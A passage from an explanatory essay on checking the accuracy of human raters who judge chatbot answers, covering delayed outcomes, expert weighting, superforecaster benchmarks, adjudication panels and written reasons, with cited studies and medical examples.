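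The buyer doesn't need to learn every outcome. Lehmann points out that honesty remains the best choice as long as each answer has some chance of being checked. A buyer could ask about ten studies and pay to replicate only one.

The main drawback is the delay. The tired 50-year-old may not have a diagnosis for a year, and the buyer needs many such outcomes to judge a rater. If one rater is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the standard error of the difference after 100 outcomes each is about seven percentage points, so the weaker rater could still score higher by chance. After 400 outcomes each, the standard error is about three points. By the time that many outcomes are known, the company has probably replaced the model and may have lost touch with the raters.

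Outcomes can also depend on the judgment the buyer is trying to check. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a student. She can make her rating match the outcome by rating the student badly. In the medical project, if the chatbot tells the man to wait a month and he does, nobody will find out what blood tests would have shown this week.

For questions that take decades to settle, a buyer can judge experts by how they did on other questions. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* describes a method that gives more weight to experts with better measured performance, and links it to Bamber and Aspinall's 2013 estimates of future sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. The buyer has to assume that experts who were right about past questions will be right about the new one.

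Another substitute for known answers is to score people against the forecasts of "superforecasters", who have unusually good records. Lehmann describes an experiment with 1,284 people from Prolific, in which some participants earned more if they correctly predicted the superforecasters' forecasts. These participants were about as accurate as those paid according to what really happened, and more accurate than those paid a flat fee. But this method gives participants a reason to withhold anything they know that the superforecasters don't.

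### Panels and written reasons

Many projects send items on which raters disagree to an adjudication panel, whose members discuss each one and settle on an answer. The panel usually sees only these items, so it won't catch a mistake that all the raters made.

Discussion increases agreement, as it did for the two experts who judged whether texts were factually consistent. Researchers need tasks with an answer key to find out whether it also makes people more accurate. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a hard language task on Mechanical Turk. Some workers wrote reasons for their answers, and workers who had answered differently read these and could change their minds. This improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%, and the whole procedure was much more accurate than simple voting. Exchanging arguments in writing may have reduced the influence of whoever sounded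 most confident.

There is also some evidence from medicine. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (Krause et al., 2018), retina specialists graded photographs of diabetic patients' eyes separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. When the consensus differed from the majority vote, the most common reason was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Once one specialist points to a bulge, the others can look again. But the researchers also judged everyone against the consensus, so the study can't show how often the consensus was wrong. It's also unclear how much discussion would help with the toddler's fever, since both paediatricians can already see the danger signs in the brief answer.

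Some buyers ask for written reasons without a panel. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked people to estimate a fair risk score, which has no correct value, and paid a $5 bonus to the 10% who gave the most detailed and persuasive reasons. Such a bonus may get people to think harder, but it also favours good writers, and a chatbot can produce detailed, persuasive reasons for either side.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of chatbot answers before choosing one, and which reason they selected, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". People who reread text agreed with each other more often, while those who repeatedly switched between the two answers disagreed more often. The link between people's reasons and their agreement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

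A written reason is most useful when it contains something another person can check. A physician might prefer the answer that recommends blood tests because tiredness and weight loss together can be a sign of cancer, which a colleague can look up. A paediatrician might prefer the reassuring answer about a fever because frightened parents don't take in instructions. The buyer could test that by showing each answer to some parents and asking them an hour later when they would take the child to hospital.
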